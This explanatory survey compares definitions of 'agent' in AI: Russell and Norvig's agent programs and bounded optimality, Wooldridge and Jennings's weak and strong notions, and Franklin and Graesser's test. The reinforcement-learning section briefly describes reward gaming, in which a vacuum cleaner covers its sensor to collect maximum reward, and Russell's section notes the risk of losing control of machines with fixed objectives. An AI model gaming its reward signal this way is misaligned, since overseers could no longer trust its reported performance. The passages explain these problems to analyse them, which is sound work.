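4 + 16 + 64 + … + 1,048,576 = 1,398,100

A table covering a full 1,000-step lifetime could not be built, because the number of entries would have over 600 digits. The three-rule program produces the same actions without a table. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the table and the rules are two agent programs for the same agent function, and they would get the same score.

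The simple cleaner's program is smaller than a full lookup table mainly because it ignores past percepts. It needs an action for only four percepts, and one rule covers the two that include dirt. Tables for real tasks are much larger. Russell and Norvig estimate that an hour's driving by a taxi with one video camera would need a table of more than 10²⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ entries. Even if someone could store such a table, nobody would know how to fill it in.

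Russell and Norvig compare this to finding square roots. Engineers once looked them up in large printed tables, and a calculator now runs a five-line program based on Newton's method. Russell and Norvig think AI can do something similar for intelligent behaviour in general.

### Five designs for an agent program

Russell and Norvig describe four basic agent designs and a way to add learning to any of them. They use an automated taxi to explain what each design adds.

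A simple reflex agent is purely reactive. The taxi might have the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake". This works if a single video frame shows whether the car is braking. With some older cars, a single frame doesn't show this, because the brake lights look too much like the tail lights. A taxi with only this rule might brake all the time behind such a car, or never.

The vacuum cleaner has a similar problem if it loses its location sensor. It perceives only "dirty" or "clean", so it must use the same rule for "clean" in both squares. If the rule is to move left, a cleaner that starts in A pushes against the wall forever. If the rule is to toss a coin to choose a direction, the cleaner reaches the other square in two steps on average. Randomness helps this agent because it cannot remember what it has already tried.

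A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal state to represent what it can't currently see. For the brake lights, it may be enough to store the previous frame and check whether two red lights came on together. To update this state, the agent needs a model of how the world changes by itself and in response to the agent's actions. An overtaking car, for instance, will usually be closer than it was a moment ago. The model doesn't have to be symbolic and can be as simple as a logic circuit, so a model-based agent may still be reactive in Ferber's sense.

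A goal-based agent also has information about which situations are desirable. To decide whether to turn left at a junction, the taxi needs its destination as well as the positions of the other cars, and it has to work out which actions will get it to that destination. This takes more computation than following rules but makes the agent easier to change. When it rains, a goal-based taxi can update its information about how well its brakes work and adjust all the behavior that depends on it, whereas a reflex taxi would need many new rules.

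A utility-based agent can compare different ways of reaching a goal. It has a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose a motorway usually takes 20 minutes but has a one-in-four chance of a jam that makes it 60, while a back road always takes 35. Both lead to the station, so the goal of getting there doesn't determine which is better. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores −30 on average and the back road −35. If taking more than 40 minutes means missing a train, and this subtracts another 100 points, the motorway's average falls to −55 and the back road is better.

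Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internal version of the performance measure. An agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external performance measure if the two agree, but otherwise it may be very effective at producing the wrong result. They also stress that an agent can be rational without a utility function, as the vacuum cleaner is.

In a learning agent, everything described so far becomes the "performance element", the part that chooses actions. A critic provides feedback on how well the agent is doing to a separate learning element, which changes the performance element. If the taxi swerves left across three lanes, the critic observes other drivers swearing, and the learning element adds a rule against the manoeuvre. A problem generator suggests experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces.

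Russell and Norvig think a rational agent should learn, and they connect learning to autonomy. Wooldridge calls an agent autonomous if it acts without intervention and controls its own state. Russell and Norvig instead call an agent autonomous if its behaviour depends on its own experience and not just on what its designer knew. For example, a dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball away, it goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. Nobody is controlling the beetle, but it lacks autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

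### The best program for a machine

So far the definition has ignored the time an agent needs to think. Russell and Subramanian write the perfectly rational agent as

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

Here f is an agent function, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of the histories the agent produces in them. The formula picks the best of all agent functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. In tournament chess, a program could in principle find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but it would lose on time first. They suggest that the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

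One response is to have the agent choose how much to think before each decision, which Russell and Norvig call metalevel rationality. But this choice also takes time and can be harder than the original problem.

Their alternative is bounded optimality, which applies the standard to programs:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**)

M is a particular machine, L_M is the set of all programs that can run on it, and V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility when M runs program l. The slow chess program belongs to L_M but scores badly, because V includes the games it loses on time. An ordinary computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, so some program always meets the standard.

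Russell and Subramanian prove results for simple cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. The machine has several procedures for choosing an action, each with a running time and an average quality. If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

An uncertain deadline is more interesting. Their example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then uses the best answer it has. The slowest procedure gives the best answers but finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running all three, fastest first, is worth

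0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The first term covers deadlines between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the fastest procedure has finished, and the second covers later deadlines. The third procedure never finishes, because it would need 14 seconds in all. Running the five-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25.

Bratman and his colleagues proposed intentions as a way to limit deliberation. Under bounded optimality, an agent with intentions is one candidate program, and it is good if it performs well on the given machine. Pollack's Tileworld experiment can be seen as a small search for a good program, since it compared levels of commitment by their results.

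The best program is hard to find. Russell and Subramanian had not found it for chess on an eight-megabyte computer. For most agents, then, bounded optimality defines the designer's goal but can't be used to check whether the designer has reached it.

### Is every program an agent?

Franklin and Graesser object to the first step of the definition. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, including a payroll program, which they wanted to exclude.

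Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysis. Franklin and Graesser quote them and agree that real-world categories have fuzzy edges, but still want a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs.

*Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the term even more broadly, listing the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. Only "purposive" agents have preferences, and whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling assumption. In the 2023 edition, the corresponding list in *Agents and Environments* keeps the lamp, omits wind and gravity, and includes a corporation.

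The reply works for a textbook about design, because someone building a taxi doesn't need to know whether calculators are agents. It is less helpful to someone who has found an unfamiliar system and wants to know what it is.

Russell and Norvig give a narrower test for whether a taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent or as a mere object, like a wave or a leaf in the wind. The vehicle counts as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. A chess opponent clearly passes this test. The test makes agency depend on which description works best, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

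### Rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, keeps both steps of the definition. The agent perceives and acts, and it tries to maximise an expected score. The usual score is a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The designer supplies the rewards and leaves the agent to find the behaviour.

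One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After each action the agent receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The vacuum cleaner has four percepts and four actions, so it stores 16 estimates, one for each pair. If they all start at zero, α is 0.5 and sucking in a dirty square earns a reward of 1, the estimate for sucking there rises to 0.5 after one try. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook calls such agents "model-free" because they can learn which action is best without learning how it changes the environment.

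Reinforcement learning changes where the score comes from. In the original definition, the performance measure is outside the agent and applies to states of the environment. A learning agent needs feedback it can receive, so Russell and Norvig treat part of its percept as a reward or penalty. Their example is a taxi that gets no tips from passengers it has shaken up. They insist that the agent must not be able to modify the standard to fit its own behaviour, but an agent may still be able to affect its percepts without improving anything else. A vacuum cleaner rewarded whenever its sensor reads "clean" could get the maximum reward by covering the sensor, much like the self-delusion that Russell and Norvig wanted to rule out.

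### When nobody can write down the objective

Russell himself has since criticised the definition. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that AI has always worked within a "standard model", in which people design systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He expects this model to become untenable in real applications because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly. In another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that people may lose control of a capable machine that pursues a fixed objective.

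In 1995, Russell and Norvig treated the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner, an early version of this problem, as a reason to choose the performance measure carefully. In the fourth edition, which has a section called "Unknown Preferences", they accept that the measure may be unknown, either because the designer isn't sure how to write it down or because nobody knows yet who the user will be. They also note that people's choices can provide information about their preferences.

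Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Imagine a cleaner that finds some papers on the floor. It thinks there is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 1 point, and a 20% chance that they are somebody's notes, in which case removing them costs 10. Asking the owner costs 0.1. The expected scores are:

- Remove the papers: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2
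- Leave them: 0
- Ask, and remove them only if they are rubbish: 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7

The cleaner asks the owner, although nobody gave it a rule about asking. It still chooses the action with the best expected performance, as the second step of the 1995 definition requires, but it no longer treats the performance measure as known. Its designer still has to decide what counts as evidence of the owner's wishes, and a cleaner that misreads the owner's answer could throw the notes away.

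## Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong notions of agency

In 1995, the year Russell and Norvig published a textbook built on one definition of an agent, Wooldridge and Jennings described how researchers were already using the word. In an earlier survey, they had looked for a single test of agency, but the candidates either counted transistors as agents or excluded Brooks's robots. This time they set out two notions. They thought the weak one was "relatively uncontentious", since it didn't mention minds and researchers in many fields already used it. The strong one was for those, mostly in AI, who thought of agents in terms of beliefs and intentions.

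### What the weak notion requires

An agent in the weak sense is a computer system, usually a piece of software, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent communication language.
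- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it also takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

Jennings and Wooldridge illustrate all four in a 1996 magazine article, also called *Software Agents*. They imagine a program that gets cinema tickets for Saturday night and books a restaurant nearby. It does the whole job by itself (autonomy) and negotiates with the programs that represent the cinemas and restaurants (social ability). If the user's favourite restaurant is full, it tries another (reactivity). It might also look up the last train home without being asked (pro-activeness).

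An agent in the weak sense doesn't need a body or a model of the world. Wooldridge and Jennings say a simple way to picture such an agent is as a process running on a Unix computer. One of their examples is the "softbot", or software robot. It senses with commands such as `ls`, which lists files, and acts with commands such as `mv`, which moves them.

The properties are still harder to meet than they look. Wooldridge uses "social ability" to mean dealing with others who have their own goals, not just exchanging data, as computers do millions of times a day. An agent may have to work out what the others want, negotiate with them or pay them.

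The weak notion also requires an agent to use a communication language. Steels's rock collectors shared information only by dropping crumbs, and Herbert fetched soda cans without sending messages to anyone. The weak notion therefore excludes Herbert, although Wooldridge and Jennings had rejected an earlier test because it excluded Brooks's robots. Wooldridge's 1999 chapter no longer mentions a language and requires only that the agent be able to interact.

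Pro-activeness is hard to define. If a programmer writes a rule that makes the booking program check the trains after every evening booking, the user sees initiative, but the program is only following an instruction. Wooldridge and Jennings thought that a truly autonomous agent would have to generate its own goals, and that researchers had done very little work on this. If pro-activeness requires generating goals, few programs in 1995 could have been agents.

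### The strong notion

An agent in the strong sense has the same four properties, and people also design or build it using concepts that normally apply to humans, usually mental ones such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers went further and worked on characters with emotions, or gave their programs cartoon faces.

The strong notion includes the weak one, so it excludes Shoham's light switch. We can describe the switch as believing that we want current, but it fails the weak notion because it does nothing until somebody flicks it.

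An agent can be cognitive without being strong. In Concurrent MetateM, a language by Michael Fisher, the programmer describes an agent's behaviour in a logic of time, and the computer executes that description directly. Wooldridge and Jennings class the language as deliberative because it uses the techniques of symbolic AI, but its agents aren't defined in mental terms, as the strong notion requires.

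Wooldridge and Jennings describe a strong agent as one "either conceptualised or implemented" using human concepts, and an agent can be conceptualised this way without being implemented this way. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, for example, designed agents by specifying what the agents should know. A programmer might state that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A compiler turns these statements into a simple circuit that contains no symbols and does no reasoning.

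Under the survey's wording, whether something is a strong agent depends partly on how its designer thought about it. The designer of this agent conceived it in terms of knowledge, so it can be a strong agent if it has the other four properties, even though nothing in the circuit corresponds to a stored belief. An identical circuit would not qualify if another engineer built it without thinking about knowledge.

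Wooldridge and Jennings also don't fully separate the two notions. In a later section of the survey, they write that being an intentional system, one whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, seems to be necessary for agenthood. They add that any description of an agent should include at least one attitude about information, such as belief, and one that guides action, such as desire, neither of which the weak notion requires.

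### Lind's objection

Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, argues that both notions are too strict. On Lind's reading, the strong notion requires the program to contain explicit representations of beliefs and other mental concepts, so you have to look inside the program to check, which Lind calls a white-box view. The weak notion takes a black-box view, which considers only what can be observed from outside, but it still requires a minimum set of properties.

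The strong notion also includes agents that people merely think of in mental terms, like the circuit. The weak notion requires some knowledge of the inside, because autonomy includes control over the agent's own actions and state. A program that chooses to grant every request looks the same from outside as one that cannot refuse.

Lind proposes a "very weak notion", under which the designer decides what counts as an agent. He draws on McCarthy's view that mental descriptions are useful when they help people understand a program. Lind argues that the goals we ascribe to a program probably match what its programmer intended, so describing it this way makes the software easier and cheaper for other people to maintain.

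Shoham objected that calling a light switch an agent gains us nothing. Lind replies that treating every component as an agent makes a design clearer and saves designers from arguing about which components qualify. Lind's only evidence is personal experience that such arguments can be annoying. The claim is plausible for a team working on a single system, but people outside the team would learn nothing about a component from hearing it called an agent, not even whether it can refuse a request.

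### Optional attributes

Wooldridge and Jennings list four other attributes that people sometimes associate with agents:

- Mobility is the ability to move around a network. In the commercial language Telescript, an agent's program and current state travel to another machine, where the agent carries on running.
- Veracity means that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information.
- Benevolence means that agents have no conflicting goals, so each one always tries to do what others ask of it.
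- Rationality is meant in Galliers's sense, which judges an agent by its own goals.

These attributes suit some applications better than others. The booking program could save network traffic by moving to the machine that hosts the cinema and restaurant programs. But according to the 1996 article, mobile agents have most of the hallmarks of computer viruses, so they need extra security. Benevolence is a reasonable assumption if one team builds all the agents, but not if a restaurant's program is trying to get a higher price from the customer's program. Rationality is optional here, although it is central to Russell and Norvig's account.

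### Agents and intelligent agents

In *Applications of Intelligent Agents* (1998), Jennings and Wooldridge redefined an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Of their original four properties, they kept only autonomy in the definition. They grouped the other three as "flexibility", which makes an agent intelligent. Wooldridge made the same distinction between agents and intelligent agents in 1999.

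Under this definition, a thermostat and the mail-watching program xbiff are agents, but not intelligent ones. Jennings and Wooldridge admit that it "may seem strange" to call such things agents. They then say they will use "agent" as short for "intelligent agent", so they rarely use the broader meaning in the rest of their chapter.

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) reached the opposite conclusion the same year. It made flexibility part of the definition of an agent, so thermostats and xbiff are not agents, although they are situated and autonomous.

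Later definitions also varied. In 2000, Jennings still required flexibility, but defined it only as responding in time and acting in anticipation of future goals. He also required an agent to have clear boundaries, and said that his conditions were necessary but not sufficient. Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, returned to the four properties of 1995, including the communication language.

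| Source | What an agent needs | Thermostat and xbiff |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995 | Autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness | Not classified |
| Jennings and Wooldridge, 1998 | An environment and autonomy | Agents, but not intelligent |
| Jennings and colleagues, 1998 | An environment, autonomy and flexibility | Not agents |
| Wooldridge, 1999 | An environment and autonomy | Agents, but not intelligent |
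| Jennings, 2000 | An environment, autonomy, flexibility and clear boundaries | Not classified |

The two 1998 publications give the same account of what a thermostat can do and differ only in what they call it. Neither specifies which part of flexibility the thermostat lacks. It responds promptly to the temperature, so the missing parts must be initiative and interaction with others.

This is less clear for xbiff, because it does tell a person about new mail. According to the 1996 article, simple "gopher" agents have all four properties, and one example is a program that tells its user when a share price moves 10% away from its average. It's hard to see what that program has that xbiff lacks, so Jennings and Wooldridge seem to have become stricter by 1998.

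### When a plan fails halfway

Wooldridge says it is easy to build a system that pursues goals or one that reacts, but hard to build one that balances the two. Every ordinary procedure in a computer program is goal-directed in a sense. Its programmer assumes that certain conditions, called preconditions, hold when it starts, and intends it to produce a certain result. This approach works well for a compiler, which translates a program into machine code, because nothing it depends on changes while it runs.

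Suppose the booking program's procedure is to choose a film that ends by 9:30, buy the tickets and then book a table for 9:45. The procedure assumes that a nearby restaurant has a table at that time. If somebody else takes the last one while the program is buying the tickets, this precondition fails midway, and the program may crash or leave the user with tickets but no dinner. The goal can also lapse. If the user falls ill on Saturday afternoon, there is no longer a reason to finish the procedure.

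The program could avoid this by checking its assumptions before each step. But if it also reconsidered the whole evening whenever a cinema changed its listings, it might never buy a ticket. Wooldridge compares these failures to those of two kinds of manager. One sticks with a project long after it has become pointless or certain to fail, and the other keeps switching between projects and finishes none.

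In the 1996 article, the program chooses a film and then looks for a restaurant. If it can't find one, it goes back and considers another film or another showing. This is a sensible compromise as long as it hasn't paid for the tickets. Pollack's Tileworld trials measured a similar trade-off, and the more committed agents usually did better. In 1999, Wooldridge considered the general problem essentially unsolved, despite the many proposed designs.

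### Why an agent is not just an object

Many programmers saw nothing new in agents, because they already worked with objects. An object holds data and has methods, which are procedures that other objects can call. It can control its state by keeping its data private, but it cannot control its behaviour, because a public method runs whenever another object calls it. Jennings describes objects as "totally obedient to one another".

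Suppose two companies keep their diaries in software and one wants to move a meeting with the other. If the other company's diary is an object with a public method for moving meetings, the first company's program can move the meeting by calling that method. If the diary is an agent, the program can only send a request. The agent checks its owner's other plans, then agrees or refuses.

This matters mainly when different organisations build the parts, because when one team designs the whole system, all the objects serve a common purpose. Wooldridge had heard the point expressed as a slogan, that objects do it for free and agents do it for money. Wooldridge and Ciancarini changed the ending to "because they want to", which is more accurate because an agent may agree to a request without being paid.

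Agents and objects also differ in when they are active. The standard object model has only one thread of control, a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out in order, so an object usually sits idle until another object calls it. Each agent has its own thread and keeps observing its environment, updating its state and choosing actions. A diary agent, for example, could notice a clash and suggest a new time without being called.

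Programmers can reply that objects can do all of this. A method can begin by checking whether to carry out the request, and languages such as Java let a program run several threads. "Active objects" also have their own threads and can act without being called. Wooldridge accepts these points but says he is comparing agents with the standard object model, which provides none of this by itself. He describes active objects as essentially agents that may lack flexibility.

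Wooldridge's 1999 definition does not require an agent to be flexible, so active objects are agents in the same way as thermostats. The reply therefore undermines the claim that agents in the broad sense are new, and leaves only intelligent agents as something new.

It was also unclear how much programmers would gain from using agents. Jennings made a qualitative case for them in 2000 because there were no data comparing them with other methods on productivity or reliability. Jennings and Wooldridge acknowledge that people could have built most existing agent applications in other ways. They also warn that a system of agents has no overall controller, so it may be a poor choice when responses must be guaranteed within a fixed time. And because each agent sees only part of the situation, it may make decisions that are bad for the system as a whole.

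### Expert systems

According to Wooldridge, expert systems, which solve problems or give advice in a specialist field, were the most important AI technology of the 1980s. He distinguishes them from agents mainly because they are disembodied. MYCIN, for example, dealt only with its user and never directly with a patient. People also don't generally expect an expert system to cooperate with other programs.

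Wooldridge and Jennings had included "a user via a graphical user interface" among the possible environments of an agent, which weakens the distinction. If a user can be an environment, then the answers typed into MYCIN are percepts and its advice is an action. MYCIN would then have an environment, though it would still need the other properties to count as an agent.

Some expert systems also control equipment directly, and Wooldridge says these look very much like agents. His example is ARCHON, which Jennings and Wooldridge describe as a platform for building multi-agent systems. Engineers used it to manage electricity transport in northern Spain and to control a particle accelerator. Programmers can also put an "agent wrapper" around an old program so that it can work with newer ones. The old program may reason exactly as before, so a program can become an agent through a change in how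 it connects to its surroundings.

### Three meanings of "reactive"

"Reactive" has at least three meanings in these texts. In the weak notion, it means that an agent responds to changes in good time. When Wooldridge and Jennings discuss how to build agents, a reactive architecture is one with no central symbolic model of the world and no complex symbolic reasoning. In the formal model of Wooldridge's 1999 chapter, a purely reactive agent is one that ignores its history.

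A system can be reactive in one of these ways and not in the others:

| System | Responds in good time | Works without a symbolic model | Ignores its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brooks's robot Allen | Yes | Yes | No |
| OASIS, the air-traffic system | Yes | No | No |
| Slow planner that starts afresh at every step | No | No | Yes |

The slow planner builds a complete symbolic description of the present situation before each action and reasons about it for an hour. It is purely reactive in the formal sense, because its choice depends only on the present. But few people would call it a reactive agent, and it would be too slow to be useful on a busy road.

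Whether a system responds in time also depends on its environment. Brooks's robot Allen avoided the people and objects around it partly because Brooks kept the moving obstacles slow. Wooldridge's formal model can't express this kind of reactivity, because it doesn't represent how long an agent takes to choose an action.

*The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems* (Wooldridge, 1992) traces an older meaning of "reactive" to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who called a system reactive if its main role is to maintain an interaction with its environment. An operating system is reactive in this sense, but a compiler is not, because it produces its output and stops. Most agents are reactive in Pnueli's sense, regardless of how much they reason.

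Critics of reactive agents usually mean agents that lack a model or a memory. Their objections don't apply to reactivity as the weak notion defines it. OASIS is reactive in that sense, even though Ferber would class its agents as cognitive.

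## Franklin and Graesser's test for telling an agent from a program

People often told Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, who worked on agents at the University of Memphis, that agents sounded just like computer programs, and asked what the difference was. The two wrote their 1996 paper to answer them. They collected ten definitions of "agent" then in use and checked, for several of them, whether an ordinary payroll program would qualify. They thought it shouldn't, so they wrote a definition that excludes it.

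### Ten definitions and a payroll program

Russell and Norvig's definition, read loosely, covers every program, including the payroll program. Jose Brustoloni's definition excludes the payroll program because it requires agents to act purposefully in the real world, but it also excludes all software agents. Michael Coen, who was building the SodaBot system at MIT, defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. Franklin and Graesser thought this definition would exclude almost all standard programs.

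Other definitions didn't make clear whether a payroll program was an agent. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, required an agent to pursue its goals autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and Franklin and Graesser couldn't tell whether this excluded the program. IBM defined agents as working for a user with "some degree of independence" and using some knowledge of what the user wants. Franklin and Graesser left open whether this covered a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day each month. They also left open whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would have Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties.

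The payroll program can show only that a definition is too broad. To check whether a definition was too narrow, Franklin and Graesser needed examples of things that should count as agents. They chose people, most animals, some mobile robots such as Herbert, software agents, and the simulated creatures of artificial life. They suspected that every definition, including their own, came from the examples its author had in mind.

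Franklin and Graesser also noticed that "agent" commonly means either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. IBM's definition uses the second meaning. Franklin and Graesser defined the first, because nobody can act for another person without acting. *Governing AI Agents*, a legal paper from 2025, quotes their definition to show that computer scientists mean something different by agency than lawyers and economists do.

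### The definition clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that:

- is situated in an environment and is part of it;
- senses that environment and acts on it;
- does so over time;
- pursues its own agenda;
- affects, by acting, what it will sense in the future.

The payroll program arguably senses and acts, since it takes in data and produces output. But it doesn't act over time, because it runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's words, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Its output also wouldn't normally affect what it senses later. Franklin (1997) adds in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* that the user is the one who acts, using the program as an instrument, much as a carpenter uses a hammer.

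A spell checker that runs on request typically fails the test for the same reasons. One that monitors text as it is typed and corrects mistakes immediately may well be an agent, because it runs continuously and its corrections change the text it monitors. Both programs do the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a program is an agent.

A thermostat meets every clause of the definition. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. A bacterium also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accepted these results as a risk of proposing any definition, and placed the thermostat at the low end of a range with humans at the top. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), however, classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" and not an agent, because it uses its set temperature only to compare it with the current temperature.

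### What counts as affecting later sensing

Petrie (1996) thought the last clause was too open to interpretation to be objective, in *Agent-based engineering, the Web, and intelligence*. For example, when the mail-watching program xbiff changes its icon, the mailbox stays the same, but the user may notice and read the mail, and xbiff then finds no unread mail. If effects that pass through a person count, the payroll program may also qualify, because an underpaid employee will complain and somebody will enter a correction that the program reads next month.

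In the panel discussion after Franklin and Graesser presented their paper, Petrie called for an operational version of their definition, one that people could apply to actual systems. The published paper includes a first attempt, which describes an agent by its environment, senses, possible actions, drives, and way of choosing what to do.

Their model of the environment resembles Wooldridge's, but the function that gives the next state, T : X → X, combines the changes the agent makes, A, with all other changes, P.

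For a thermostat, the state might be the room temperature and whether the heater is on, and the sensor returns only the temperature. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on below 19°C and off otherwise, and the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. At 18°C, the thermostat turns the heater on and next reads 19°C, whereas it would have read 17°C if it had left the heater off.

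By this comparison, an action affects later sensing if a different action would have led to a different reading. This makes the clause more exact but doesn't settle the case of xbiff, because that depends on whether the modeller includes the user in the environment.

Petrie preferred a test based on messages, at least for agents that work together by exchanging them. His example is a printer daemon, a program that handles printing in the background. An ordinary daemon might reply that it can't print a file because the machine holding it is down. A better one would store the request and, when the machine was running again the next day, ask whether the user still wanted the file. Petrie thought the second daemon felt more like an agent because it started an exchange instead of only answering one. The test is easy to apply, but he admitted that it might also count some database servers as agents,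 which people usually consider too simple to qualify.

### Whose agenda?

Suppose a payroll program starts itself every month and stores each employee's total pay for the year so far, which it reads the next month to calculate tax. It now acts over time, and its output affects its later input. Only the clause about pursuing its own agenda could still exclude it.

Franklin and Graesser don't define "agenda", and they let an agent's goals come from a designer. They even imagine an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells it, so it asks George what to do and then does it. They say this agent acts autonomously, although it is near the boundary of their definition.

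In 1997, Franklin traced the agenda to drives, an agent's built-in sources of motivation. Drives give rise to goals and subgoals, and the most specific of these make up the agenda. An agent doesn't have to represent its drives explicitly. A thermostat's only drive, to keep the temperature within a range, is part of its wiring. By this standard, the self-starting payroll program seems to have a drive to pay people on time. Franklin could reply that the program's user is the one who acts, but a thermostat also has a user, who sets the dial.

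Other definitions have the same problem. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most rely on words such as "action" and "goal" that themselves need defining. Their own definition requires an agent's norms, the standards by which its behaviour succeeds or fails, to come from the agent itself. A bacterium that moves towards nutrients meets this requirement because it has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks. The tremors of Parkinson's disease are not actions on this account, because the person's body produces them but they don't serve any of the person's own norms.

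A thermostat would fail this test because people choose the temperature it maintains and its existence doesn't depend on maintaining it. The test gives "own" a much clearer meaning, but it would also exclude most of the software that Franklin and Graesser wanted to include.

### The robot in the dark

Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light, even if nothing inside it has changed. It can't sense that environment, so it fails the second clause. By contrast, they read Russell and Norvig as requiring only that there be some environment in which the system is an agent, a condition the robot would meet even in the dark.

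This means a system that relies on sight can stop being an agent in the dark and become one again when the lights come on. Designers can treat this as a reminder to check that a robot's sensors suit the place where it will work.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a thermostat has agency depends on the choice of reference frame, including where to draw the thermostat's boundary and what to count as its goal. Whoever describes the thermostat makes these choices, whereas the darkness of a room is a fact about the world.

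### Sumpy, one agent and four

Franklin and Graesser's main software example is Sumpy, which saves disk space on a Unix computer by compressing and backing up files. Hongjun Song built it with Brooks's subsumption architecture, so a programmer can add a maintenance task without changing the existing layers. *Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes one layer that uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, and another that restricts Sumpy to times when the computer isn't busy.

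Sumpy senses and acts by issuing Unix commands. It has four parts: Wanderer moves between directories, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up copies them, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when many people are using the system. Each part meets the definition of an agent because it can sense and act, has a simple agenda, runs continuously and affects what it senses next. Sumpy as a whole also meets the definition.

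The parts can suppress one another. Compressor, for example, can block Wanderer's actions. Franklin and Graesser compare Wanderer to a person in jail or in a lift, who has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. The comparison is reasonable if we treat Compressor as part of Wanderer's environment, which is allowed because an agent's environment can include other agents.

Not every agent divides up this way. The layers of a vertically layered design are unlikely to be agents, because most of them have no direct access to the sensors and actions. A group of agents may also not be an agent itself. Several scheduling agents arranging a meeting for their users pursue a common goal, but the group lacks persistence because it breaks up afterwards and may never form again.

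### A tree and a list of features

Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further restrictions. They suggest two ways to divide it. One is a tree like those that biologists use for living things:

```
Autonomous agents
    Biological agents
    Robotic agents
    Computational agents
        Artificial life agents
        Software agents
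            Task-specific agents, such as Sumpy
            Entertainment agents, such as Julia
            Computer viruses
```

Franklin and Graesser defend the top level of their tree of agent types by noting that even very young children distinguish living things, artefacts and abstract concepts. The lower levels are harder to defend, because a program written to entertain people also has a task, and one could instead divide software agents by control structure or programming language.

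The other method starts with the basic definition and adds features. By that definition, every agent is reactive, meaning it responds in good time, as well as autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. It may also communicate, learn, move between machines, act without a script, or have a believable personality. These five optional features give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Mobile learning agents, for example, are a subclass of mobile agents.

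Franklin and Graesser can therefore treat many of the earlier definitions as descriptions of different subclasses. Wooldridge and Jennings's agents become communicative agents. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required agents to reason about what they perceive and do, so hers become reasoning agents. But this classification loses some of the differences between definitions. IBM's agents and those of KidSim, an Apple project, both become "task-specific" agents, although IBM's must act for a user or another program and KidSim's need not.

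*Agents or Programs*, a 2009 blog post, objects that the categories are arbitrarily chosen and may be contentious, though it accepts the definition as a basic guide for discussion. The criticism is more damaging to the tree than to the list of features, which doesn't need an order. In a tree, somebody has to decide whether to divide agents first by learning or by mobility, and this choice determines which agents end up close together.

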